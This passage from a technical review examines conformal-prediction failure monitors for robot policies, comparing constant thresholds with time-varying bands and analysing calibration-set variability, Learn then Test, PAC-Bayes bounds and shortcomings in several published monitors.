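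In *Joint Registration and Conformal Prediction for Partially Observed Functional Data*, Wang, Kurtek and Zhang (2025) combine registration with conformal prediction to predict the missing part of a curve, such as the rest of a day's traffic. They find each warping function by comparing the slopes of the curves, using a distance that stays the same when both curves are warped in the same way. The template is an average of a separate set of curves. Using a calibration curve as the template would break exchangeability, because registration would treat that curve differently from the others.

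Their theorem gives pointwise coverage of at least 1 − α for the registered (time-aligned) curve. It doesn't guarantee coverage of the whole curve at once or of the curve in its original timing. In a simulation with 100 two-peaked curves and a 90% target, they predicted a new curve from its first half. When the timing of the peaks varied, the whole curve stayed within its pointwise limits in 36% of cases without registration and 67% with it. This comparison favours registration because the registered intervals have to contain only the aligned curve. When the timing didn't vary, the rates were 69% without registration and 68% with it.

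The fixed end point is a problem for alarms because the user can't compute the full warping function until the episode is over. Treating a short success as a longer curve with its end missing doesn't help either. Wang and colleagues assume that observation stops at a time independent of the curve, but a robot episode stops because the task is complete.

Alignment can also hide failures. If the robot hesitates for a long time above the peg while its score stays normal, alignment compresses the delay and the episode looks like an ordinary success. Wang and colleagues predict the warping function separately, and a monitor that aligned episodes would also need a separate check on their timing.

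### Indexing by estimated progress

A monitor can align episodes as they run by estimating the progress p_t at each timestep t from the observations so far. The band then has a threshold for each level of progress p instead of each timestep, and an episode's deviation is the maximum over t of (s_t − μ(p_t))/σ(p_t). In the example, the monitor would compare the peak of 5 with the placing threshold whether it came at timestep 3 or timestep 5. The guarantee holds even if the estimator is inaccurate, provided the user trains it on other data and applies it the same way to every episode.

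Detection depends much more on the estimator. If the robot drops the nut but the estimate is still "placing", the monitor applies the high placing threshold to an episode that has already failed. A robot that freezes during placing can also stay under that threshold indefinitely.

Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate progress while the episode is still running. To train the estimator, they label each moment of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time remaining and fit a linear function from the policy's activations to that label. They need the final length only to create the labels. However, they don't use the estimate to index a band. Their score is the estimated fraction remaining minus 1 − t/μ_T, where μ_T is the average length of a success, so the score still depends on the elapsed time t.

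Slow successes score higher even with a perfect estimate. For a success of length L, the true fraction remaining is 1 − t/L, and the score is t(1/μ_T − 1/L). The score is largest at the end, where it equals L/μ_T − 1. With an average length of 20, a success that takes 26 timesteps reaches a score of 0.3.

A constant threshold of 0.3 would then limit successes to 26 timesteps, but the monitor can stop some failures sooner than a simple time limit would. If a robot stalls halfway through the task, the estimate stays at 0.5 and the score passes 0.3 after timestep 16. Bhardwaj and colleagues set the threshold on held-out demonstrations. If the policy moves more slowly than those demonstrations, its successes will lag behind them and cause more false alarms than α allows.

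### After the longest calibration episode

If no two episodes have the same length, a new successful episode runs longer than all n successful calibration episodes with probability 1/(n+1), which is 5% for n = 19 and 1% for n = 99. Timesteps beyond the longest calibration episode matter more for failures, since a stuck robot often keeps running until the time limit.

The user can carry the last mean and modulation values forward to H. This preserves the guarantee if the user takes those values from A and applies the same rule to any longer episodes in B. The extended part of the band isn't based on normal scores from those timesteps, so it may be too high or too low for the stage a slow robot has reached. Switching the monitor off instead also preserves the guarantee, but leaves stuck robots undetected.

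The user can instead raise an alarm as soon as an episode outlasts the longest successful calibration episode. This is a max-score threshold on elapsed time, with a false-alarm rate of up to 1/(n+1). With 19 calibration episodes, the time limit alone uses the whole 5% false-alarm allowance. With 39, it uses 2.5%, which leaves 2.5% for a band calibrated on the same episodes. By the union bound, the total is at most 5%. All of this assumes a longest permitted length H. A robot without one needs a different kind of alarm rule.

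## How close does one calibrated monitor come to its target?

The limits derived so far hold on average over calibration sets. An engineer, however, records one calibration set, computes one threshold and may use it for months. The resulting monitor's false-alarm rate can be several percentage points above or below α. Some published monitors can miss α by more because their calibration omits steps that the theorem requires.

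### What the average hides

In the rank argument, we calculate how often the new episode ranks too high when it and the n calibration episodes are drawn together. Statisticians call the result a marginal guarantee because it averages over both the calibration set and the new episode.

If 1,000 laboratories each recorded 99 successful episodes of the same policy on the Square task, set a max-score threshold at α = 0.05 and ran one more successful episode, about 50 would get a false alarm. The risk would differ between laboratories, because each threshold depends on the episodes recorded. Some laboratories would happen to record episodes with unusually low peak scores, so their thresholds would be too low and would keep causing extra false alarms. Others would record a few extreme peaks, and their monitors would rarely interrupt any episode, including failures.

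The realised false-alarm rate, R, is the probability that a new successful episode raises an alarm when the calibration set stays fixed. The conformal guarantee limits only the average of R over possible calibration sets.

### The distribution of the realised rate

We assume that the successful episodes are independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability, and that no two have the same maximum score. Each calibration episode has a value v, the share of all possible successes with a higher maximum. For example, an episode whose maximum is higher than that of 97% of successes has v = 0.03. These values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

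The threshold is the r-th highest calibration maximum, where r = n + 1 − k. R, the share of successes above the threshold, equals the v of the episode with that maximum, so R is the r-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. R therefore follows the Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution, whose mean is r/(n + 1).

The chance of any particular excess follows from counting. R is greater than x exactly when fewer than r of the n values lie below x, and each value does so with probability x. Therefore

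P(R > x) = P(Bin(n, x) ≤ r − 1),

where Bin(n, x) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability x.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95 and r is 5, so R follows Beta(5, 95). Its mean is exactly 5% and its standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95/101), or 2.2 percentage points. The chance that R exceeds 5% is the chance that Bin(99, 0.05) is at most 4, which is 44%. So about 440 of the 1,000 laboratories have a monitor whose R exceeds the 5% target, even though the theorem holds.

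| Calibration episodes | Standard deviation of R | Middle 90% of monitors | Chance that R exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 0.3% to 14.6% | 38% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 2.0% to 9.0% | 44% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% | 48% |

With more calibration data, the false-alarm rate rarely exceeds its target by much, but the chance that it exceeds the target at all rises towards 50%, because the distribution of the rate becomes more symmetric around its mean. The surgical study mentioned earlier calibrated on 19 episodes per task. If the theorem's conditions held, each of its thresholds had a 13.5% chance of producing a false-alarm rate above 10%.

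Testing also adds chance variation. If a laboratory calibrates on 99 successful episodes and tests on 100 others, the measured false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points around 5%, so a measured rate of 8% is no sign of a mistake. Ward and colleagues used seven calibration and seven test episodes, for which the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 16 points. They reported 17, so chance alone accounts for nearly all of the spread between their splits.

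### Buying a guarantee for one calibration set

The engineer can set a stricter requirement, that R be at most α with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Meeting it requires only a higher threshold or more episodes.

Suppose the threshold is the highest of the n calibration maxima. R exceeds α only if none of the n episodes is among the fraction α of successes with the highest peaks, which has probability (1 − α)^n. For α = 5%, this probability is 10.5% with 44 episodes and 9.9% with 45, so this threshold requires at least 45 episodes to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 90% confidence.

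| α | Average guarantee | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

These are the smallest calibration sets that give a finite threshold. For a functional band, they apply to set B, which determines the height.

This confidence requires a higher threshold, so the monitor misses more failures. A threshold set at the highest of 45 maxima has an average false-alarm rate of 1/46, or 2.2%, well below the 5% that the user would accept. With 99 episodes and 90% confidence, the threshold has to be the second-highest maximum instead of the fifth-highest, which lowers the average rate from 5% to 2%. With 999 episodes, it is the 41st-highest instead of the 50th, and the average rate is 4.1%. With a large calibration set, the stronger guarantee therefore adds few missed failures.

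The confidence applies to one threshold. If a company calibrates 20 tasks separately, each with 90% confidence, it should expect up to two of the 20 monitors to exceed 5%. The company can be 90% confident that none of them exceeds 5% if it sets δ to 0.5% for each task, which requires at least 104 successes per task.

The calibration episodes also need to be independent, so new starting positions help more than repeated attempts from the same one. Suppose the 45 episodes come from nine starting positions, with five attempts at each, and the attempts from one position all have nearly the same peak. The calibration set then has effectively nine independent peaks, and the chance that R exceeds 5% is 0.95^9, or 63%, instead of 10%.

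### Learn then Test

The calculation above handles one error rate and one threshold. Learn then Test, a 2021 framework by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three co-authors, extends it to several error rates at once. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test.

Consider false alarms alone. For a given threshold, the hypothesis is that the true false-alarm rate is above α. If the user counts c calibration successes with an alarm, the binomial p-value is

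p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ c),

the largest probability of seeing so few alarms if the hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

Testing many thresholds this way raises the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. Fixed-sequence testing prevents this increase. The user orders the thresholds in advance, here from highest to lowest, accepts each one whose p-value is at most δ, and stops at the first whose p-value is above δ. The user can't accept any bad threshold without accepting the first bad one in the sequence, and the probability of accepting that one is at most δ.

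With 99 successful calibration episodes and α = 0.05, the p-value is 0.6% if none raises an alarm, 3.9% if one does and 12.2% if two do. At δ = 0.10, Learn then Test therefore lowers the threshold until a second episode would raise an alarm, and stops at the second-highest maximum. This is the same threshold as before, so Learn then Test adds nothing to the Beta calculation when only false alarms are being controlled.

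Its advantage appears when the user also wants to limit missed failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on failed episodes as well as successful ones. It requires a false-alarm rate of at most α and an early detection rate of at least β, counting a detection as early if the alarm comes no later than the moment the failure becomes apparent. A vision-language model marks that moment in each video, so the guarantee depends on that model's labels.

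Each threshold has a p-value for each of the two requirements, and the larger one determines whether the threshold passes. The lowest thresholds cause too many false alarms and the highest miss too many failures, so a sequence of tests that began at either end would probably stop at once. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start 40 sequences at different points on a grid of 181 thresholds and divide δ = 0.10 among them. Of the accepted thresholds, they choose the one that detected the most calibration failures early. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none, which means the score or the data can't support the requested rates.

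Because of this division, each sequence has to reach a p-value of 0.25%. Certifying a 5% false-alarm rate therefore takes at least 117 successes with no alarms, compared with 45 if there were only one sequence. In the main simulated benchmark, the calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successes, and the lowest false-alarm target was 10%. The real-robot runs had 12 to 14 successes, which Podolinsky and colleagues judged too few for Learn then Test. With so few successes, even a max-score threshold is finite only if α is at least about 7%.

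They also report that max-score thresholds met the false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks. Each run has a single calibration set, so we would expect a similar figure even if the marginal guarantee held.

With limits on both the false-alarm rate and the missed-failure rate, the user can bound the share of alarms that are false. In the earlier example, the monitor interrupted 5% of successes and caught 80% of failures, and 36% of its alarms were false. If it is guaranteed to do at least that well on both rates, then at most 36% of its alarms are false. A false-alarm limit alone can't give this bound, because the monitor might catch no failures at all. The calculation also needs a reliable estimate of how often the policy fails, which may change when the robot takes on new tasks.

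### Conformal bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) were already concerned with the difference between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds with high probability. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, they applied conformal prediction to a toy problem with many different training sets. The average error stayed below the 5% target, but the average plus one standard deviation exceeded it, so many of the individual predictors missed the target.

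Their alternative uses PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It trains a probability distribution over neural networks instead of a single network, and bounds the distribution's average error. As with a max-score threshold, each episode counts as one observation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training episodes,

true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

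KL measures how far training has moved the distribution from a starting distribution that didn't depend on those N episodes. The penalty grows as the networks adapt more to the data. The same episodes can therefore be used to train a predictor and to certify it, which split conformal prediction doesn't allow.

Farid and colleagues tested this on a drone avoiding obstacles, using 10,000 simulated environments for the starting distribution and another 10,000 for the final one. With randomly placed obstacles, the bound on all errors was 12.8% and the measured error in simulation was 10.1%. With hidden obstacles, the bound was 15.4% and the measured error was 12.5%. For a robot arm grasping mugs, with 5,000 environments in each set, the bounds were also about two to three percentage points above the measured errors.

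Such PAC-Bayes bounds are close only because simulation supplies thousands of episodes. With 45 episodes and 90% confidence, the bound's square-root term adds at least 23 percentage points, even if KL is zero. Setting the alarm threshold at the highest of the 45 episodes' maximum scores limits the false-alarm rate to 5% with the same confidence. But PAC-Bayes addresses a much harder problem, since it covers missed failures and every distribution over networks that training might produce, while the max-score threshold covers only false alarms for a score the user fixed beforehand.

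A monitor can also meet a bound on total error and still be useless. In a toy problem from Farid and colleagues, when 12.5% of episodes fail, the predictor with the lowest total error never raises an alarm. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate PAC-Bayes bounds for false alarms and missed failures.

The average rate across monitors lies within 1/(n+1) of its target, but the rate of one particular monitor varies around that average by an amount proportional to 1/√n, as the fall from 2.2 to 0.7 points in the earlier table illustrates. Farid and colleagues describe conformal prediction as more sample-efficient, with an error that shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N, but this is true only of the average. They also call reducing the share of bad predictors "non-trivial", which is too pessimistic for a threshold on one number per episode, because the user only has to choose a higher-ranked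 calibration maximum.

### Hardware bands with too few episodes

All these calculations assume that the user follows the procedure. Xu and colleagues use α = 0.05 throughout, and setting the band's width at that level requires at least 19 successes. Their eight hardware configurations used 23, 23, 23, 18, 14, 14, 13 and 12. In the five with fewer than 19, the conformal quantile is infinite, so a monitor that followed the theorem would never raise an alarm.

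The published thresholds are finite because the formula takes the ordinary 95% quantile. The next table shows how this affects successful episodes under the calibration conditions, assuming that deviations are measured upwards and have no ties.

| Successes for the width | Configurations | Deviation that sets the width | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that R exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | highest | 7.7% | 54% |
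| 13 | 1 | highest | 7.1% | 51% |
| 14 | 2 | highest | 6.7% | 49% |
| 18 | 1 | highest | 5.3% | 40% |
| 23 | 3 | second-highest | 8.3% | 68% |

The sets of 23 have the worst results, although they are the only ones large enough for the theorem to apply. The corrected formula selects the highest of the 23 deviations, which gives an average rate of 4.2%, but the software uses the ordinary quantile, which selects the second-highest. If the software used the corrected rank, and the highest deviation whenever that rank exceeded n, the three sets of 23 would meet the target and the other rows would stay the same.

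An excess of up to 3.3 points is small compared with the effect of a new towel colour, but these bands don't support a claim of 95% coverage. With 12 successes, the lowest α that can be guaranteed is 1/13, or 7.7%. Choosing a stricter α doesn't change the threshold, because the ordinary quantile of 12 deviations is the largest deviation for every α from 1% to 8%. Xu and colleagues noticed that changing α made little difference on hardware, and they attribute this to the small number of episodes.

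Two conditions of the theorem can also conflict when the sets are small. For four bands, Xu and colleagues recorded new successes in the altered setting, which made exchangeability between calibration and test episodes more plausible. But three of these bands had only 13 or 14 successes for computing the width, too few for the chosen α. At α = 0.10, nine would have been enough.

### What an approximate level means

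*Robot-WATCHDOG* scores how far the positions of objects, and the relations between them, depart from expert demonstrations, and builds a functional band from held-out demonstrations. The paper acknowledges that the band's level is approximate because the quantile is uncorrected, which matters mainly when there are few demonstrations.

The paper also reports that α does not match the measured results. At α = 0.05, the band flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal timesteps, and at α = 0.99 it flagged 10% to 15%. But α refers to whole episodes, so these figures don't show whether the band is calibrated. If episodes have 100 timesteps, flagging 0.2% of timesteps could mean false alarms in 20% of episodes, with one flagged timestep each, or in 2%, with ten each. At α = 0.99, nearly every normal episode should cross the band at least once, but most of its timesteps can still stay below the band.

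The choice of α affects *Robot-WATCHDOG*'s results far more than the missing correction does. Its main results after calibration average over α from 0.80 to 0.95. A correctly calibrated band at those levels would raise a false alarm in roughly 80% to 95% of normal episodes. The paper scores individual timesteps, so a brief crossing has little effect on its results, but a robot that stopped at the first alarm would rarely finish its task.

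### One set of episodes for the whole band

A more serious shortcut is to skip the split into sets A and B. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) monitors long tasks, some of which take thousands of control steps. A world model predicts what should happen after the policy's next actions, and a second network turns these predictions into a failure score. *Foresight* claims that its functional band keeps the episode-level false-alarm rate at α under mild exchangeability assumptions.

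The appendix describes a different procedure from the theorem's. It uses the same n successful calibration episodes for every step, with no separate set B. It averages their scores to get the mean curve, estimates the modulation function from them, and takes an ordinary quantile of their scaled deviations.

The calibration sets were also small. Zhang and colleagues divide the episodes into three folds, hold one out for testing and use an eighth of the rest for calibration. At the overall success rates, this would give about 26 successes in 42 episodes for the LIBERO tasks, 10 in 27 for the ManiSkill-Long stacking and packing tasks, and 17 in 33 for household tasks. For the best version of the monitor, the selected α was 0.02 on the first two benchmarks, which requires 49 successes, more than either set would contain. On the third it was 0.20, for which 17 are enough.

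An example with ten episodes shows how reuse lowers the threshold. Suppose the modulation function is the standard deviation of the ten scores at each timestep. None of these scores can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above their mean, because an extreme score raises both the mean and the standard deviation. So the height h can't exceed 2.85. A new episode's scores have no such limit. If scores are normally distributed and there are 20 independent timesteps, a new episode would cross the threshold at least 21% of the time, although α is 2%. If the modulation function were instead the largest amount by which any of the ten scores exceeded the mean, the rate would be 85%.

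Real scores are correlated over time, which makes the problem smaller. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the form of their modulation function, and the published accuracy figures don't show how large the effect was. Those figures are balanced accuracies, and the value for the ManiSkill tasks, 0.80, is compatible with any false-alarm rate from 0% to 40%.

Two other choices weaken the guarantee. The part of the world model that predicts the effects of actions is also trained on the calibration episodes, which may lower their scores and therefore the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also try 15 values of α and keep the one with the highest balanced accuracy across the folds. α is therefore a tuning parameter, chosen partly for its effect on detected failures, rather than a false-alarm rate the user set in advance.

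### Checking a finished monitor

An engineer who inherits a monitor with any of these shortcuts can test the finished threshold directly on fresh successful episodes, using the binomial calculation from Learn then Test, without reconstructing the calibration. If 45 new successes produce no false alarm, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% with 90% confidence. If the engineer decides beforehand to tolerate one false alarm, the same guarantee requires 77 successes.

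The engineer has to fix the number of episodes before looking at the results, and can't reuse the same episodes to test an adjusted threshold after a failure. Even a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1% has a 36% chance of failing, because a single false alarm in 45 successes is enough to fail it. The 45 episodes are often more useful for setting a new height for the existing band. The band keeps its shape, regardless of how the original developers chose it, and using the highest of the 45 new deviations as its height gives the same 5% limit with 90% confidence.

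## Does a time-varying threshold detect failures better than a constant one?

A max-score threshold and a functional band calibrated at the same α have the same limit on false alarms, so the choice between them depends mainly on which catches more failures and how soon. Calibration uses only successful episodes, so it can't measure either. The band caught more failures than the max-score threshold in some published experiments and fewer in others, and some of these experiments may have changed other things besides the threshold.

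### Two meanings of "conservative"

A threshold can be conservative in the sense that it raises fewer false alarms than α allows. The Bonferroni thresholds in the earlier example were conservative in this sense, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% where the user accepted 5%. Lowering all the thresholds together until the rate reaches 5% corrects this.

A threshold can also be conservative because it is too high for much of the episode and misses failures there. This is the main problem with the max-score threshold. Its false-alarm rate is already within 1/(n+1) of α, so lowering the threshold would gain almost nothing before the rate exceeded α. The noisiest stage of the task sets the threshold for every other stage, and only a threshold that varies over the episode can avoid this.

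A calculation shows how much the threshold's shape can matter. Suppose a successful episode has ten quiet timesteps, where scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and ten noisy ones, where they have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are independent and normally distributed, and the constant and time-varying thresholds each have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. A failure raises the score by 3 at a single timestep.

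| | Quiet timestep | Noisy timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold | 7.57 | 7.57 |
| Band | 2.40 | 7.80 |
| Chance that the constant threshold catches the failure | almost 0% | 67% |
| Chance that the band catches it | over 99% | 58% |

The band has to be slightly higher than the constant threshold at the noisy timesteps, because false alarms at the quiet ones use up some of its 5%. Compared with the constant threshold, the band's detection rate is nine percentage points lower in the noisy stage and nearly 100 points higher in the quiet stage. With these numbers, the band catches more failures overall if more than about 8% of them happen in the quiet stage. If the nut only slips while the arm is placing it on the peg, and placing is the noisy stage, the constant threshold is better.

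### When the band has nothing to follow

The example assumes that the engineer knows the mean curve and that the quiet and noisy stages come at the same timesteps in every episode. If the scores of successful episodes have no regular profile over time, the true mean curve is flat, and a band with the correct mean and spread is the same as a constant threshold.

An estimated band detects failures less reliably than a constant threshold when the score distribution is the same at every timestep. Suppose the scores at all 20 timesteps have the same normal distribution and the user estimates the mean curve by averaging five episodes. The estimate at each timestep is then typically off by 0.45 standard deviations, and calibration raises the band's height by about 10% to keep the false-alarm rate from increasing. A failure that raises the score by three standard deviations at one timestep triggers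 an alarm with probability 58% under the constant threshold and roughly 48% under the band.

Irregular timing has a similar effect, as in the earlier examples of fast and slow episodes and of pooled tasks.

So a band should help most when the policy performs one task at a steady pace and the user has enough successful episodes to estimate the curve. It should help least with a generalist policy whose tasks have little in common.

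### A band for STAC

Xu and colleagues tested how the threshold affects STAC, the score that adds up the disagreement between a policy's successive plans. In their main comparison, STAC had a constant threshold and every other score had a band, so differences there could come from either the score or the threshold. In a separate test, they gave STAC a band as well. They used four simulated tasks: Square, Transport (two arms pass a hammer between them), Toolhang (a robot assembles a frame) and Can (a robot moves a can between bins). They ran each task with the normal camera and with the camera raised during the episode. All times are in control steps.

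| Setting | Average completion time | Weighted accuracy, constant | Weighted accuracy, band | Detection time, constant | Detection time, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 151 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 352 | 119 |
| Square, raised camera | 195 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 373 | 118 |
| Transport | 469 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 655 | 313 |
| Transport, raised camera | 484 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 638 | 241 |
| Toolhang | 480 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 662 | 295 |
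| Toolhang, raised camera | 505 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 675 | 304 |
| Can | 116 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 384 | 306 |
| Can, raised camera | 116 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 386 | 208 |

Xu and colleagues count 13 improvements among the 16 pairs of results. All eight detection times improved, but only five of the eight accuracies did, and three of those five rose by no more than 0.03.

Weighted accuracy is the share of failures caught, weighted by the policy's success rate, plus the share of successes left uninterrupted, weighted by its failure rate. On Square, where the policy succeeds 90% of the time, catching failures therefore counts nine times as much as avoiding false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm in every episode would score 0.90, more than the band's 0.76.

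The accuracies still give a range for the share of failures each threshold caught. On Square with the normal camera, the constant threshold's accuracy of 0.38 means it caught roughly 31% to 42% of failures, whatever its false-alarm rate. The time-varying band caught roughly 73% to 84%. This is a large improvement in detection, but the accuracies are compatible with almost any rate of false alarms, and those rates aren't reported separately.

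The result for Can with the normal camera is weak evidence against the band. If the test used the policy that succeeded in 98% of 1,000 attempts, there were only about 20 failures. In that case, the constant threshold's accuracy of 0.31 means it caught about six failures, and the band's 0.22 means it caught about four. With the raised camera there were far more failures, and the band's accuracy of 0.05 means it caught at most about 6% of them. The drop on Transport is also substantial, and the band's accuracy of 0.46 is below the 0.63 that the same policy's monitor would get by raising an alarm in every episode.

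### What counts as the detection time

The meaning of the detection times, which look like the clearest result in the table, depends on how episodes without an alarm are counted. Xu and colleagues define detection time as an average over test episodes but don't specify how they handle these cases. In their hardware results, a missing value means that the monitor flagged no episodes, which suggests that the average excludes episodes without an alarm.

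The simulation results suggest otherwise. With the constant threshold, the averages are between 350 and 390 steps for Square and Can, and between 635 and 675 for Transport and Toolhang. This pattern would appear if most episodes had no alarm and were counted at the time limit, perhaps 400 steps for the first two tasks and 700 for the other two.

If missed failures count as detections at the time limit, the average detection time falls whenever the monitor catches more failures, even if no alarm comes earlier. Suppose the limit is 400 steps and every alarm comes at step 200. A monitor that catches 40% of failures has an average detection time of 320 steps, and one that catches 80% has an average of 240.

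If the average also includes successful episodes, as the definition implies, the Square result would count against the band. With a limit of 400 steps, the average can be 119 steps only if at least 70% of all episodes raise an alarm. Since 90% of episodes succeed, the band would have to interrupt at least two thirds of the successes. An average over failed episodes alone would not imply this. The published numbers don't show which average was used, so the fall from 352 to 119 steps may overstate how much sooner the band catches a given failure.

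A time-varying band probably does speed up detection somewhat, because a constant threshold on a running total has to exceed what successful episodes reach by the end, while a band can start low and rise with the total. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether STAC kept its running total when they added the band. If it did, much of the benefit may be specific to accumulated scores, and a score over a short recent window would benefit less.

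### The same scores with both thresholds

Römer and colleagues used such windows and applied both thresholds to the same two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for scattered actions. As before, the results are averages over five tasks and target rates from 1% to 10%. Detection time is a percentage of the longest permitted episode, measured only for failures that the monitor caught.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Detection time |
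|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are too high | constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| both scores are too high | band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| either score is too high | constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| either score is too high | band | 98% | 82% | 8% |

When an alarm required both scores, the time-varying band caught 13 percentage points more failures than the constant threshold and interrupted only three points more successes. Its average detection time was slightly later, but the two averages cover different sets of failures. If the band caught the 59% of failures that the constant threshold caught, and at the same times, it would have detected the additional 13% at an average of about 56% of the longest episode's length, which would explain the later average.

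When either score alone could raise an alarm, the band interrupted 25 points more successes but only five points more failures, so Römer and colleagues recommend the constant threshold for this rule. They explain that a band compares each score with calibration scores from the same timestep. This makes it more likely to detect a failed grasp, but it also reacts when the policy does subtasks in a different order or at a different pace. Requiring both scores to be too high at once probably filters out many of these reactions.

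Neither threshold kept to its average target of 5.5%, but most of the test episodes had altered objects or starting positions. The band may have raised more false alarms because it is sensitive to such changes, and the gap could be smaller under the calibration conditions.

Römer and colleagues also looked for the best threshold for each of seven monitors, using a measure that gives less credit for catching a failure later. Four monitors did best with a constant threshold, none with a band, and three with separate thresholds at each timestep, which have no episode-level guarantee.

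The four that worked better with a constant threshold include STAC, with a window of 15 scores instead of a running total, and the squared-distance score that Xu and colleagues used with a band. This fits the idea that accumulation explains much of the band's advantage in the STAC test. But the tasks were also different, and Römer and colleagues chose the winners using the test episodes, so small differences could have decided the ranking.

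Separate thresholds did well on this measure because they were much more sensitive. When an alarm required both scores, they caught 91% of failures, on average at 30% of the length of the longest episode, but they also interrupted 35% of successes. Römer and colleagues conclude that the two conformal thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

### A comparison over many tasks

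The most detailed measurements come from Podolinsky and colleagues, whose network computes a failure score from a generalist policy's internal activations. They compared a max-score threshold, a functional band and Learn then Test in 14 runs, using 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark. They held out individual tasks in three runs, combinations of skill and objects in another three, and an entire skill, such as pushing a button, in the other eight.

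The table gives average results on new episodes of the tasks used in calibration. As before, a detection is early if the alarm comes no later than when the failure becomes apparent.

| Target | Threshold | False alarms | Failures detected early | Runs within the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | constant | 9.3% | 53.4% | 8 of 14 |
| 10% | band | 9.8% | 33.9% | 10 of 14 |
| 20% | constant | 19.2% | 72.9% | 8 of 14 |
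| 20% | band | 18.0% | 54.4% | 11 of 14 |
| 30% | constant | 28.6% | 83.1% | 8 of 14 |
| 30% | band | 27.8% | 71.2% | 10 of 14 |
| 50% | constant | 46.1% | 92.1% | 10 of 14 |
| 50% | band | 49.0% | 90.6% | 7 of 14 |

On average, both thresholds came close to their false-alarm targets. The differences in the last column amount to two or three runs and could be due to chance variation between calibration sets. The difference in early detection is much larger. At the 10% target, the constant threshold caught nearly 20 percentage points more failures in time, and the gap almost disappeared only at targets that few users would accept.

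If both thresholds used the same score, the variety of calibration tasks could plausibly explain this. The 66 to 90 calibration successes in each run came from a pool of 159 to 209 tasks, so most tasks contributed one episode or none. The mean curve therefore averaged episodes that had little in common, and the band had no shared profile to follow.

The three methods may not have used the same score. The main text reads as if all three calibrated the new network, but the appendix calls the max-score threshold and the band the calibrators "of the baselines". In the paper's main comparison, the band calibrates other detectors, including those from *SAFE*.

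Podolinsky and colleagues summarise each detector by its average early-detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. We can approximate this average for the two thresholds by drawing straight lines between each threshold's published results at the different targets.

| | Calibration tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold, approximated | 65% | 38% |
| New network with a constant threshold, published | 68% | 41% |
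| Band, approximated | 52% | 31% |
| *SAFE*'s simpler network with a band, published | 57% | 32% |

The constant threshold's results match the new network's. The band's results are about what we would expect from *SAFE*'s simpler network, but they could also come from a band that suited the new network badly. So the 20-point gap may be partly due to differences between the two networks' scores, and the experiment doesn't establish that changing the threshold alone would cause it.

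Learn then Test, which also had to certify a minimum rate of early detection, returned no threshold at the 10% target in any of the 14 runs. With so few successful calibration episodes and 40 test sequences, it can accept a threshold only if at most one of those episodes raises an alarm, whereas the max-score threshold allows five to eight. At targets from 15% to 50%, Learn then Test returned no threshold in four to seven runs.

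In every run where it did return one, both requirements held on the calibration tasks, but it was conservative in the first sense. At the 15% target, its false-alarm rate was 5.3% and it caught 39% of failures early, compared with 14.2% and 65% for the max-score threshold. The 5.3% and 39% figures cover only the seven certified runs.

### False alarms on new tasks

On the held-out tasks, the shape of the threshold made little difference to the false-alarm rate. At the 10% target, the constant threshold interrupted 15.6% of successes and the band 14.9%. At the 30% target, the rates were 57% and 54%. The target held in seven runs for the constant threshold and five for the band at 10%, and in none and one at 30%. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 21% of runs for the baselines, which is lower than both shares at the 10% target.)

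Learn then Test met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the runs where it returned a threshold, mostly because it started further below the target. Podolinsky and colleagues treat these percentages as trends because several runs shared the same held-out tasks.

The band in *SAFE* had similar trouble on new tasks. A band can account for changes during an episode that also occur in the calibration episodes, but not for a task on which every score is higher than in calibration.

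### Choosing between the two

Choosing between the two thresholds after seeing their results can weaken the guarantee. If an engineer calibrates both at 5% on the same episodes and then keeps the one that seems better, the union bound only limits the false alarm rate to 10%, because every false alarm from the chosen threshold is a false alarm from one of the two. Choosing on set A, or on other episodes not used to set the height, preserves the 5% guarantee. A band is worth trying if the highest scores in A come at about the same timestep in most episodes.

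Recorded failures give a more direct answer, but a small sample of them can mislead. Suppose the band catches 36 of 50 failures and the constant threshold catches 30. The comparison depends on the failures that only one of them catches. If the band catches nine of these and the constant threshold catches three, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time even if the two were equally good.

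## What does adaptive conformal inference guarantee instead?

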